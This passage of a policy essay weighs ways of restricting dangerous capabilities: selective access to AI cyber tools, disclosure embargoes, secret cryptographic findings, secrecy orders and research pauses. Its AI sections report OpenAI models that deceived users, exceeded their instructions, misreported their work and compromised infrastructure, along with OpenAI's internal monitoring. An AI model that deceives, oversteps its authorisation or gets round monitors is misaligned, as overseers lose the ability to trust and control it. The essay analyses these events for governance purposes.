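Selective access lets AI companies decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and notes that AI companies can sell the access they restrict. The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and choosing partners by how many people an attack would affect favours large firms. But Lindner expects smaller companies to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks.

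Anthropic's main reply is that giving some organisations access also protects people who don't have it. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a dentist with one computer gets the fix too. This is a good reason to admit the makers of common software first. Their fixes cover a large part of what small organisations run, but not software written for a single hospital or water company, or equipment that nobody updates. Even people who install updates have to do so before attackers work out the flaw from the patch.

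Anthropic has also widened access. In August it announced a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Individuals can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. But they need a paid plan and cannot apply for the higher tiers, so an independent researcher may still be unable to use the model to write an exploit that proves a flaw is serious. In June, when about 200 organisations had access, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need it.

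Other countries have a similar complaint. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a foreign power company that wants to test its own grid depends on a government it has no vote in. Similarly, in the H5N1 dispute, Fouchier's team had started with a virus from Indonesia, but under the redaction plan Indonesian health officials might have had to apply abroad for details of the team's work.

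Wider access would make leaks more likely, as the arithmetic above shows, and general release would give attackers the tool too. A small firm with no security staff might not know how to use Mythos, but it would be exposed to attacks by criminals who did. A delay that lets its suppliers patch their products would probably help such a firm more than access would. The objection is much stronger for people who could use the tool at once and lack only money or connections, such as open-source maintainers, independent researchers and the cyber-response teams of poorer countries. A developer could meet much of the objection by reserving places for them in the first group and paying for their use, which would add few potential leakers.

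## Embargoes and how long they should last

An embargo withholds a capability until a set date or event. It suits discoveries that a countermeasure can make mostly harmless, such as a software flaw that the vendor can patch. The embargo has to last long enough for someone to prepare the countermeasure. But each extra day gives other people more time to make the same discovery, and AI models have made that more likely.

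### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Software security has the most developed rules for embargoes. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw works through these steps with the vendor, or with the volunteers who maintain an open-source program:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately, which starts a clock.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a fix.
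3. The vendor releases the fix to users.
4. The finder publishes the details, either when the clock runs out or some time after the fix.

Publication lets other developers look for the same mistake in their own programs. It also shows customers how quickly the vendor acted.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives the company's rules for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027.

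| Situation | What Anthropic aims to do |
|---|---|
| The flaw is of high or critical severity | Publish after 30 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner |
| The flaw is less severe | Publish after 45 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner |
| The vendor has not replied after 15 days | Take the report to an outside coordinator and keep the original deadline |
| The vendor is making progress but needs longer | Allow 14 more days on request |
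| Attackers are already using the flaw | Publish after 7 days, with up to 7 more if the vendor is working on a fix |
| A patch is out | Wait about 30 days before publishing the full technical details |

A vendor can't extend the deadline by staying silent. The deadline is shortest when attackers are already exploiting the flaw, because secrecy no longer keeps it from them and users who know about the danger can at least switch off the affected feature.

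The wait after a patch gives users time to install it. That can take a while because many products contain other companies' code. Tim Willis of Project Zero, the Google team that looks for security flaws, points out that a chip maker may have a fix ready long before the companies that use its chips pass it on to their customers.

### Why finders set a deadline

The vendor pays for the fix, but its users suffer most of the harm from delay. Without a deadline, a vendor can keep asking for another month while it works on features that customers will pay for. With a deadline, delay also harms the vendor, because its customers will learn on a known date that it left them exposed.

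A vendor may expect the finder to back down from the threat, because publishing an unfixed flaw also hurts the users the finder wants to protect. If the finder extends the deadline whenever a fix is late, vendors learn that they can be late. Finders can avoid this by committing to the same deadline for every vendor and keeping to it. Anthropic's 14-day extension is a compromise, because a vendor gets it only by showing progress.

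Pressure from deadlines is less useful with volunteers, who were already struggling to keep up with Anthropic's reports. A suggested patch would probably help them more.

### The chance that a finding stays private

Suppose that on any day there is the same small chance *r* that somebody else discovers the flaw. The chance that it is still private after *t* days is then:

*P*(*t*) = e^(−*rt*)

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated *r*, the rate at which others rediscover a flaw, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They studied a private stockpile of secret software flaws and found that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of them in a year. This makes *r* about 0.00016 a day, so a 90-day embargo would fail only about 1.4% of the time, which gave finders little reason to hurry.

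AI has probably made this estimate obsolete, though nobody seems to have published a replacement. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the company sees more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. If, for illustration, other people now find half of all reported flaws within 90 days, then *r* is ln 2 / 90, or about 0.0077 a day.

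| Length of embargo | Chance of failure at RAND's rate | Chance of failure if half are found in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 21% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 29% |
| 60 days | 1.0% | 37% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 50% |

Cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 reduces the risk by more than half in the last column, but a fifth of the flaws still leak.

The rate is unlikely to be constant. People tend to find the easy flaws first, so a flaw that has stayed secret for two months is probably harder to find than average. But *r* can jump on the day a developer releases a stronger model. The formula also leaves out leaks, which an institution can include by adding the daily chance of a leak to *r*. A rediscovery does harm only if the finder misuses the flaw or tells someone who will.

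### Weighing secrecy against the time a fix needs

A short embargo gives others less time to rediscover the flaw, but the vendor may not finish the fix before it ends. The following example uses invented numbers to compare the two risks.

Suppose that an attacker who finds the flaw privately does 1 unit of harm a day until the vendor fixes it. A public, unfixed flaw attracts many more attackers, who together do 10 units a day. If every rediscovery is by an attacker, the expected harm during *t* days of secrecy is:

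*t* − (1 − e^(−*rt*)) / *r*

With half the flaws rediscovered within 90 days, this comes to about 25 units for a 90-day embargo and 3 units for a 30-day one. If vendors always finish on the last day allowed, the shorter deadline saves about 22 units.

If some vendors miss the 30-day deadline and still need until day 90, each of their flaws is public and unfixed for 60 days, which does 600 units of harm. The shorter deadline is better only if fewer than about 4% of vendors miss it. At RAND's rate, the shorter deadline would save 0.6 units, so one miss in a thousand would cancel the benefit.

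The result changes if publication makes late vendors hurry. If they finish within 10 days of publication, the loss from a missed deadline is 100 units instead of 600, and the shorter deadline is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 22% of vendors miss it. Finders who want to shorten their embargoes therefore need to know how many vendors would be late, and by how much. A better estimate of *r* alone would not be enough to decide.

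### The deadlines announced in November 2026

Project Zero had followed a "90 + 30" policy since 2021. Vendors had 90 days to fix a flaw, and if they did, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details. On November 13, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that Project Zero would publish the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix was out. The period will fall to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028.

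Under the old policy, if a vendor produced a fix on day 85, the details came out on day 115. Now they come out on day 90. If a vendor produces a fix on day 10, its users now have 80 days to install it before the details come out, instead of 30.

Silvanovich gives several reasons for the change. AI helps attackers find flaws faster and makes it more likely that several people will find the same one. It also helps attackers work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the old 30-day wait could give users a false sense of security. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to argue with vendors about whether each one counts as fixed.

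Exceptions remain for flaws that are under attack or already public, and for vendors that ask for earlier publication. Project Zero will still make rare exceptions for cases like Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in computer processors.

Anthropic announced its own change three days later. It had also used a 90-day deadline, and it similarly reasoned that AI can help write fixes and that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Some high- and critical-severity reports were already past the old deadline, and Anthropic gave the maintainers 30 more days before it publishes them. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as programs that run critical infrastructure. The new deadlines do not cover findings that no human has reviewed.

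The policies differ on whether to wait after a patch. Anthropic still waits about 30 days, down from 45, before publishing full details. Silvanovich considers such a wait meaningless when attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once, though she calls that model of attackers imperfect. Less capable attackers may still need the details, so the wait probably does some good.

Anthropic gives severe flaws a shorter deadline, while Project Zero ignores severity because it does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. The calculation above supports Project Zero's approach. Doubling the severity doubles both the harm prevented by a shorter deadline and the harm caused by missing it, so the break-even point does not change. Anthropic's rule could still help a busy maintainer decide what to fix first.

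Vendors raised three objections when Project Zero consulted them:

- An immediate cut would put unfixed flaws in attackers' hands while vendors were still learning to work faster.
- Vendors would give priority to flaws with a strict deadline over more serious flaws without one.
- Vendors that could not meet the deadline might stop trying.

Project Zero responded by shortening the period in steps. The gradual change gives vendors time to prepare, which addresses much of the first and third objections. It does little about misplaced priorities, and a 30-day deadline could make them worse, since vendors will have even less time for flaws that their own staff or customers report.

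### Linux maintainers question embargoes

Some open-source maintainers doubt that AI-found flaws are worth an embargo. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote to a public security mailing list that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and to stop handling such reports in secret. He cited the growing number of reports and the risk of early disclosure. Coopersmith (2026) replied on May 20, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that other maintainers who were also receiving large numbers of reports seemed to agree, including those of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and of several programs that look up internet addresses.

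They would be right if anyone with a good AI model could find the flaw. The example above assumed that a public flaw does ten times as much daily harm as one known to a single attacker. If the flaw is that easy to find, the multiple falls towards one and secrecy achieves little. Working in public may also produce a fix sooner, because more people can help. But some AI discoveries take a lot of computing and skill, and a maintainer who assumes that every AI-found flaw is easy to find will reveal those to attackers.

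Embargoes can also fail by accident. Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Trend Micro appears to have sent several unpatched Linux kernel flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private one. Two of them scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity and could let an attacker run code remotely. A few days later, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six Linux flaws had become public, possibly including some of the same ones. One came with a working method for taking full control of a machine, and the maintainers had not yet merged a fix. A shorter embargo would leave less time for such mistakes, but might cause more of them if people have to rush.

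### HAWK and the lattice papers

A weakness in a cipher is usually much harder to repair than a flaw in one program. Programs that communicate have to use the same cipher, so a bank cannot drop an old one until its customers' software supports the replacement. An embargo held until everyone had switched could last for years.

This problem did not arise with HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. HAWK is a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to choose signature methods that would resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For a small version of HAWK, the attack reduces the work of recovering a secret key from an expected 2^64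 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026. On July 28 it published the full attack, including demonstration code, and the news went to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no users to protect, and publication helped NIST avoid adopting a weak standard.

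An embargo can also give researchers time to check that a finding is correct. Anthropic published an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Mythos found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it worked.

On November 30, Anthropic published another finding, about structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. The attack it described would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists. A practical attack would have been a strong reason for secrecy, because organisations are already adopting these standards. Anthropic showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. It said they lowered long-term confidence in structured lattices but had no practical consequences for current systems.

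### The cryptographic weaknesses that remain secret

Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day, and kept them secret. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA still urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, new methods designed to resist quantum computers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster move.

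Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

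The public still does not know which methods are affected or how badly. If the companies named the methods, other researchers would know where to look. But the partial warning also caused trouble. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the speculation that followed, including fears that attackers would soon be able to get into banks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts a sharp fall in Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. The joint statement was partly an attempt to calm people down. An institution that plans an embargo of this kind should prepare its public explanation before it gives the warning.

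Neither the companies nor the government has said what would end the secrecy. Migration to the new standards is the obvious condition, but it will take far longer than the companies' plans suggest. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish migrating. At RAND's rate of rediscovery, a secret would have about a 79% chance of lasting four years. If others had an even chance of finding it each year, that chance would be about 6%.

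RAND studied software flaws, so its rate may be far off for mathematics. Still, two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that the secret will not last until 2030. The companies have not said, however, whether they found the same weaknesses.

Replacing a cipher also does nothing for data that someone has already recorded, whereas a patch protects a computer from the day its owner installs it. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later. This is a reason for a longer embargo, because many secrets lose their value with age. It is an even stronger reason to migrate quickly, since every message sent under a weak cipher adds to what an adversary could eventually read.

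### The reported request to pause research

The US government may have tried to delay further discoveries as well as their publication. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the two companies to stop their cryptography research some weeks earlier. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Exactly what the agency asked for remains unclear.

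The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award in 2012, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that slowing research would be a mistake. She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and defenders need time. But people trust a cipher because experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would leave less reason for trust. She also does not expect discoveries to stay within one country or a few laboratories. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on this. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement and announced no pause.

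The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. VandeHei also reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. If so, pausing before developing a working attack would leave less to steal, because a thief gains more from a finished attack than from knowing that one might exist.

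The balance depends on which systems the research targets. Defenders already know they should replace the older ciphers, so they would learn little about what to do next from another attack on one. But if the new standards have a serious flaw, the world needs to find it before spending a decade moving to them. A pause that included lattice research would therefore be much harder to defend than one limited to the older ciphers.

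### The botulinum toxin sequence

Some embargoes end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. In 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from an infant with botulism produced what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work well against it. Researchers normally put a toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, but the scientists withheld this one until an effective treatment was available.

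Further work showed that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an antitoxin neutralised it. The antitoxin had existed all along, but no test had shown that it worked against this toxin. The sequence is now public.

A condition has an advantage over a date here, because nobody could have predicted how long it would take to find a treatment. If a fixed date had arrived first, the scientists would have had to publish while people were defenceless or break their own rule. But if no antitoxin had worked, the embargo could have continued indefinitely, so a condition needs a review date too. The institution should also make sure that scientists working on the countermeasure can get the material they need, since otherwise the embargo delays their work and lasts longer as a result.

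### Keeping credit during an embargo

Researchers have a reason to publish early if they fear that someone else will get the credit, as happened to Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ. In 1973, he worked out the encryption method now called RSA. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, and the method is named after three MIT researchers who discovered it independently in 1977.

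Scientists have long had ways to prove priority without revealing a discovery. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and he gave the solution two years later. The modern equivalent uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint:

1. The finder writes a full account of the discovery and adds a long random number.
2. The finder runs both through the hash function and publishes the fingerprint, which gives it a public date.
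3. When the embargo ends, the finder publishes the account and the random number.
4. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches.

Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the account, and changing even one letter of the account would change the fingerprint. The random number stops people from testing guesses. Without it, an outsider who suspected that the account was a single sentence naming a broken cipher could fingerprint likely sentences until one matched.

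A fingerprint proves that the finder had the document on that date, but not that the finding is correct. Someone could publish fingerprints of several guesses and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right, so the finder should include the whole proof or a working demonstration in the document.

A dated public notice is simpler but reveals more. In a trial that began in 2025, Project Zero announces the vendor, the product, the filing date and the deadline within about a week of reporting each flaw. Willis wanted to alert companies that use the affected code, but such a notice also establishes who reported a flaw and when. It reveals little about ordinary software, since everyone assumes that large programs have flaws, but naming a cipher that people believe to be sound could itself be the most useful clue to finding the flaw.

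If a second researcher makes the same discovery during the embargo, the first can offer to share the credit and publish together. The newcomer then has less reason to publish first, and both can wait for the fix.

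## Denial of release

Unlike an embargo, a denial has no planned end. Four different decisions fit this description, and each needs something different in order to hold.

| Decision | Example | What it needs in order to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Not making the thing | Mirror-image bacteria | Everyone who could make it refrains, or others catch those who don't |
| Making it but keeping it internal | Unreleased AI models | The owner prevents theft, escape and misuse by its own staff |
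| Suppressing the knowledge | Secret patent applications | Few people know it, and outsiders are unlikely to work it out |
| Banning its use | Blinding laser weapons | Violations are visible, and governments gain little from them |

Not making a technology gives the most protection, because nobody can steal or misuse something that doesn't exist, but this is hard to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that nobody was breaking a ban on research that advances AI. Its 28 possible methods include rewards for whistleblowers, search warrants, and auditors stationed inside AI companies. Scher expects that making the research a crime would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

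The remaining effort could be hard to find. About half of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop, and Scher knows of no way to detect every group of chips that small. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching the larger experiments that test whether an idea still works at scale.

### Secret patents in the United States

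An inventor who gets a patent normally publishes the invention in return for a temporary monopoly. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can block both the publication and the patent. The procedure has five steps:

1. The patent office screens every new application for subjects that might affect national security, as Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains, and shows the ones it flags to defence agencies.
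2. If the head of an interested agency thinks publication would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).
3. The inventor may not reveal the invention while the order is in force. Breaking the order can mean two years in prison and the loss of the patent claim.
4. The order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it a year at a time. In wartime or a declared national emergency, it continues without yearly renewal.
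5. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and can claim compensation from the agency for the damage the order causes and for any government use of the invention. If they cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more.

Proving the damage is difficult, because the order also stops the inventor from finding out what customers would have paid.

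At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office had imposed 356 new orders in the previous 12 months, nearly three times as many as the year before, and had rescinded 40. The latest total appears to be 6,543, for fiscal year 2025, from the video *Your patent sucks*.

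Agencies seem to renew these orders almost automatically. At the 2024 rate, lifting half of them would take about a century. The government has not published its current criteria (Federation of American Scientists, 2018), so outsiders cannot judge how many orders are still necessary.

Secrecy is easier to keep when the inventor already works with the government. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reports that most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government support. Orders on private inventors are rarer (18 in fiscal 2025) and raise harder questions about free speech.

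The Act works only on people who apply for a patent. A researcher who posts a discovery online gives the patent office nothing to screen, and an inventor in another country may never file in the United States. The Act is therefore a poor tool for suppressing a mathematical result or an AI method, which people often publish without seeking a patent.

### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

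Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material or the use of that material to produce energy is "restricted data" from the moment someone creates it until officials declassify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, unlike most government secrets, it does not need an official to classify it. On the government's reading, this applies even to information that a private citizen works out alone from public sources.

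The government tested that reading in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, about how hydrogen bombs work. He had used interviews and unclassified sources, and wanted to show that secrecy was preventing public debate about nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy said that the article contained restricted data and offered to rewrite it. When the magazine refused, the government sued, and in March a federal judge barred publication.

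The injunction held for about six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had researched the same subject. The letter contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. The appeals court never ruled, so it is still unclear whether the government can constitutionally restrict what a private person works out independently.

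The injunction bound only one magazine, and the publicity encouraged other people to look for the same information. By suing, the government also suggested that Morland's account was broadly right. Any attempt to suppress knowledge in open court has this problem, because the court needs to hear why the information is dangerous.

### Pauses on gain-of-function research

A funder can deny a capability by refusing to pay for it. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

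The pause halted 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them. Advisers used the time to study the risks and benefits. In December 2017, the government lifted the pause and began reviewing proposals one by one under the P3CO framework.

In 2016, NIH decided that the pause did not cover coronavirus experiments it was funding in Wuhan through the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. Critics have since argued that the experiments should have been included.

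An executive order of May 5, 2025, started a second pause. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China and Iran, and suspended such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. That summer, *Nature* reported that NIH had suspended dozens of pathogen studies.

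The order gave officials 120 days to write the policy, but the government did not publish it until July 2026, more than ten months late. The first pause led to a system for approving some of this research, while the second led to a ban on funding any of it that reviewers judge dangerous.

Scientists who depend on federal grants have little choice but to comply with either kind of rule, while companies and foreign laboratories with their own money have more freedom not to. To address this gap, the 2025 order called for a separate strategy to limit research done without federal funding.

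### Mirror-image bacteria

The proteins and DNA of every known organism have a consistent handedness, like a left or a right glove. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in mirror image. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a bacterium made entirely of mirror-image molecules might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it. They urged researchers not to create one, and funders not to support the work, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

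The scientists thought that a mirror-image bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a large, expensive effort. This was an unusually good time to refuse, because nobody had a product to give up or a rival about to finish first. Some of the signatories had hoped to make mirror-image cells. The call did not cover mirror-image molecules on their own, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so researchers could avoid the dangerous step and still keep most of the medical benefit.

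Publishing the warning also told ill-intentioned people about the danger. This was easier to accept because anyone would need a long time to act on it. A warning about something a student could build next month would be much harder to justify.

The call has no legal force. In 2025, a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but it cannot impose one. Researchers also disagree about how far work towards a whole mirror-image cell should go. They have given up little by holding back so far, but restraint will be harder to maintain if other research makes the last step easy.

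### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently by adding a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Several countries had been developing such weapons, and a Chinese company was already offering one for sale, but no army had used them widely. The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than 100 countries have joined it.

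Countries that join may not use the weapons or transfer them to anyone. The protocol does not forbid them to develop or make the weapons, so it depends much less on inspections than a ban on production would. A country that used the weapons on a large scale would leave many soldiers with the same unusual injury, which would be hard to hide.

Armies also gave up little under the ban. They could still use lasers to measure distance, guide weapons, disable optical equipment and temporarily dazzle people. No army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since.

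Agreeing early to ban a weapon is not enough if it turns out to be valuable in war. In 1899, several European powers promised not to use projectiles that spread poison gas, but by 1915 armies were using gas on a large scale in the First World War.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to carry out more complex tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model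 After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back.

These faults differ from the hacking abilities that led OpenAI to restrict parts of the original GPT-6 Astra. Conditional sharing would not have solved the problem. Vetting users protects against people who want to do harm, but an honest user with a deceptive model could still cause damage without meaning to.

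OpenAI refused to release one version of a model, then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The refusal is good evidence that the company will cancel a launch even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage, but weaker evidence about whether it would give up a capability permanently.

A developer that decides not to release a model still has the model. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but had "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users.

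### Keeping the strongest AI models internal

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026, many employees at the two companies doubted that anyone could safely release their strongest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Staff were discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

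Restricting a model to internal use keeps it away from malicious customers. It offers much less protection if the model acts against its owner's wishes, because staff may give it access to valuable code and powerful computers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The break-in at Hugging Face supports this point. The OpenAI models responsible were unreleased, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

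OpenAI responded by adding controls before release. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one form of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Automated monitors now check for behaviour such as data theft. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

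That could still give a misbehaving model an hour, which is a long time for software that works faster than people. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company under pressure might be tempted to save money by monitoring a model less if no customer will see it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between sandboxed research and release to customers. This is sensible, because a company with thousands of employees using a model has already deployed it. The model should have to pass a hazard review before internal use, and OpenAI does require an alignment test by then.

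Outsiders find it harder to check a model they cannot use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company began letting four outside groups assess its models and safeguards from inside the company in November. Such access matters more for internal models than for public ones, which thousands of independent researchers can test.

### Whether denial only moves discovery elsewhere

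A denial of release binds only people under the decision-maker's authority, so others can continue the work. Worse, if the most careful laboratory stops, a less careful one may develop the technology first.

In 1939, Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists to keep new results on nuclear fission private in case they helped Germany build a bomb. A French team published anyway. American physicists began withholding their papers the next year, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project.

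The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. Helped by spies, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952.

Restraint over human cloning has lasted much longer. The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person. Many countries forbid it, the procedure would be dangerous for the child, and few people want it. Restraint over gene-edited babies was weaker. Most scientists agreed that it was too early to try to create them, but in 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had done so in China, where a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

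Denial lasted longest where few people wanted the capability. It failed quickly where rivals feared that someone else would develop it first, and AI is closer to that case. Outsiders took only months to copy GPT-2, and today's developers compete for customers as well as prestige. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One company's release can therefore weaken another's reason for holding back.

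Denying release may still have been worthwhile even if the denial eventually fails, because a delay of a few years can be enough time to build a defence. If nobody uses the time to build one, the objection that denial is pointless because it eventually fails is mostly right.

### Whether denial gives the holder an advantage

An institution that suppresses knowledge or keeps a capability internal can still use it while others cannot. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher found a powerful method of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, which the National Security Agency already knew. They made the cipher resistant to the attack but agreed to keep the method secret. Academic researchers published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, later explained that disclosure would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

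The public benefited somewhat from this arrangement, because the new cipher was stronger. But for 16 years other people designed ciphers without knowing about the attack, and the agency was free to use it against those ciphers.

AI companies could gain more from internal models, because a general-purpose model helps with many kinds of work, including building the next model. An Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills describes a compromise in which companies keep the models but offer products based on them in fields such as science and mathematics. Outsiders would get some of the benefit, but the company would still choose which problems to work on and who could buy the results.

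The objection is much weaker when nobody makes the technology, since the scientists who declined to build mirror-image bacteria have no bacteria to exploit. But anyone who cheats then gains the advantage. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, and Russia did not acknowledge this until 1992.

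## Moving a capability between stages

An institution restricts a capability based on what it knows at the time. It also needs a transition rule that states in advance what would make it loosen the restriction and what would make it tighten it again. Without one, a temporary restriction can last for decades, or a single alarming report can end a release that was doing far more good than harm.

### What a transition rule contains

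A usable rule specifies five things:

1. **The evidence.** "No successful attack in 300 attempts by paid testers" is something an outsider can check, and "sufficient confidence in safety" is not.
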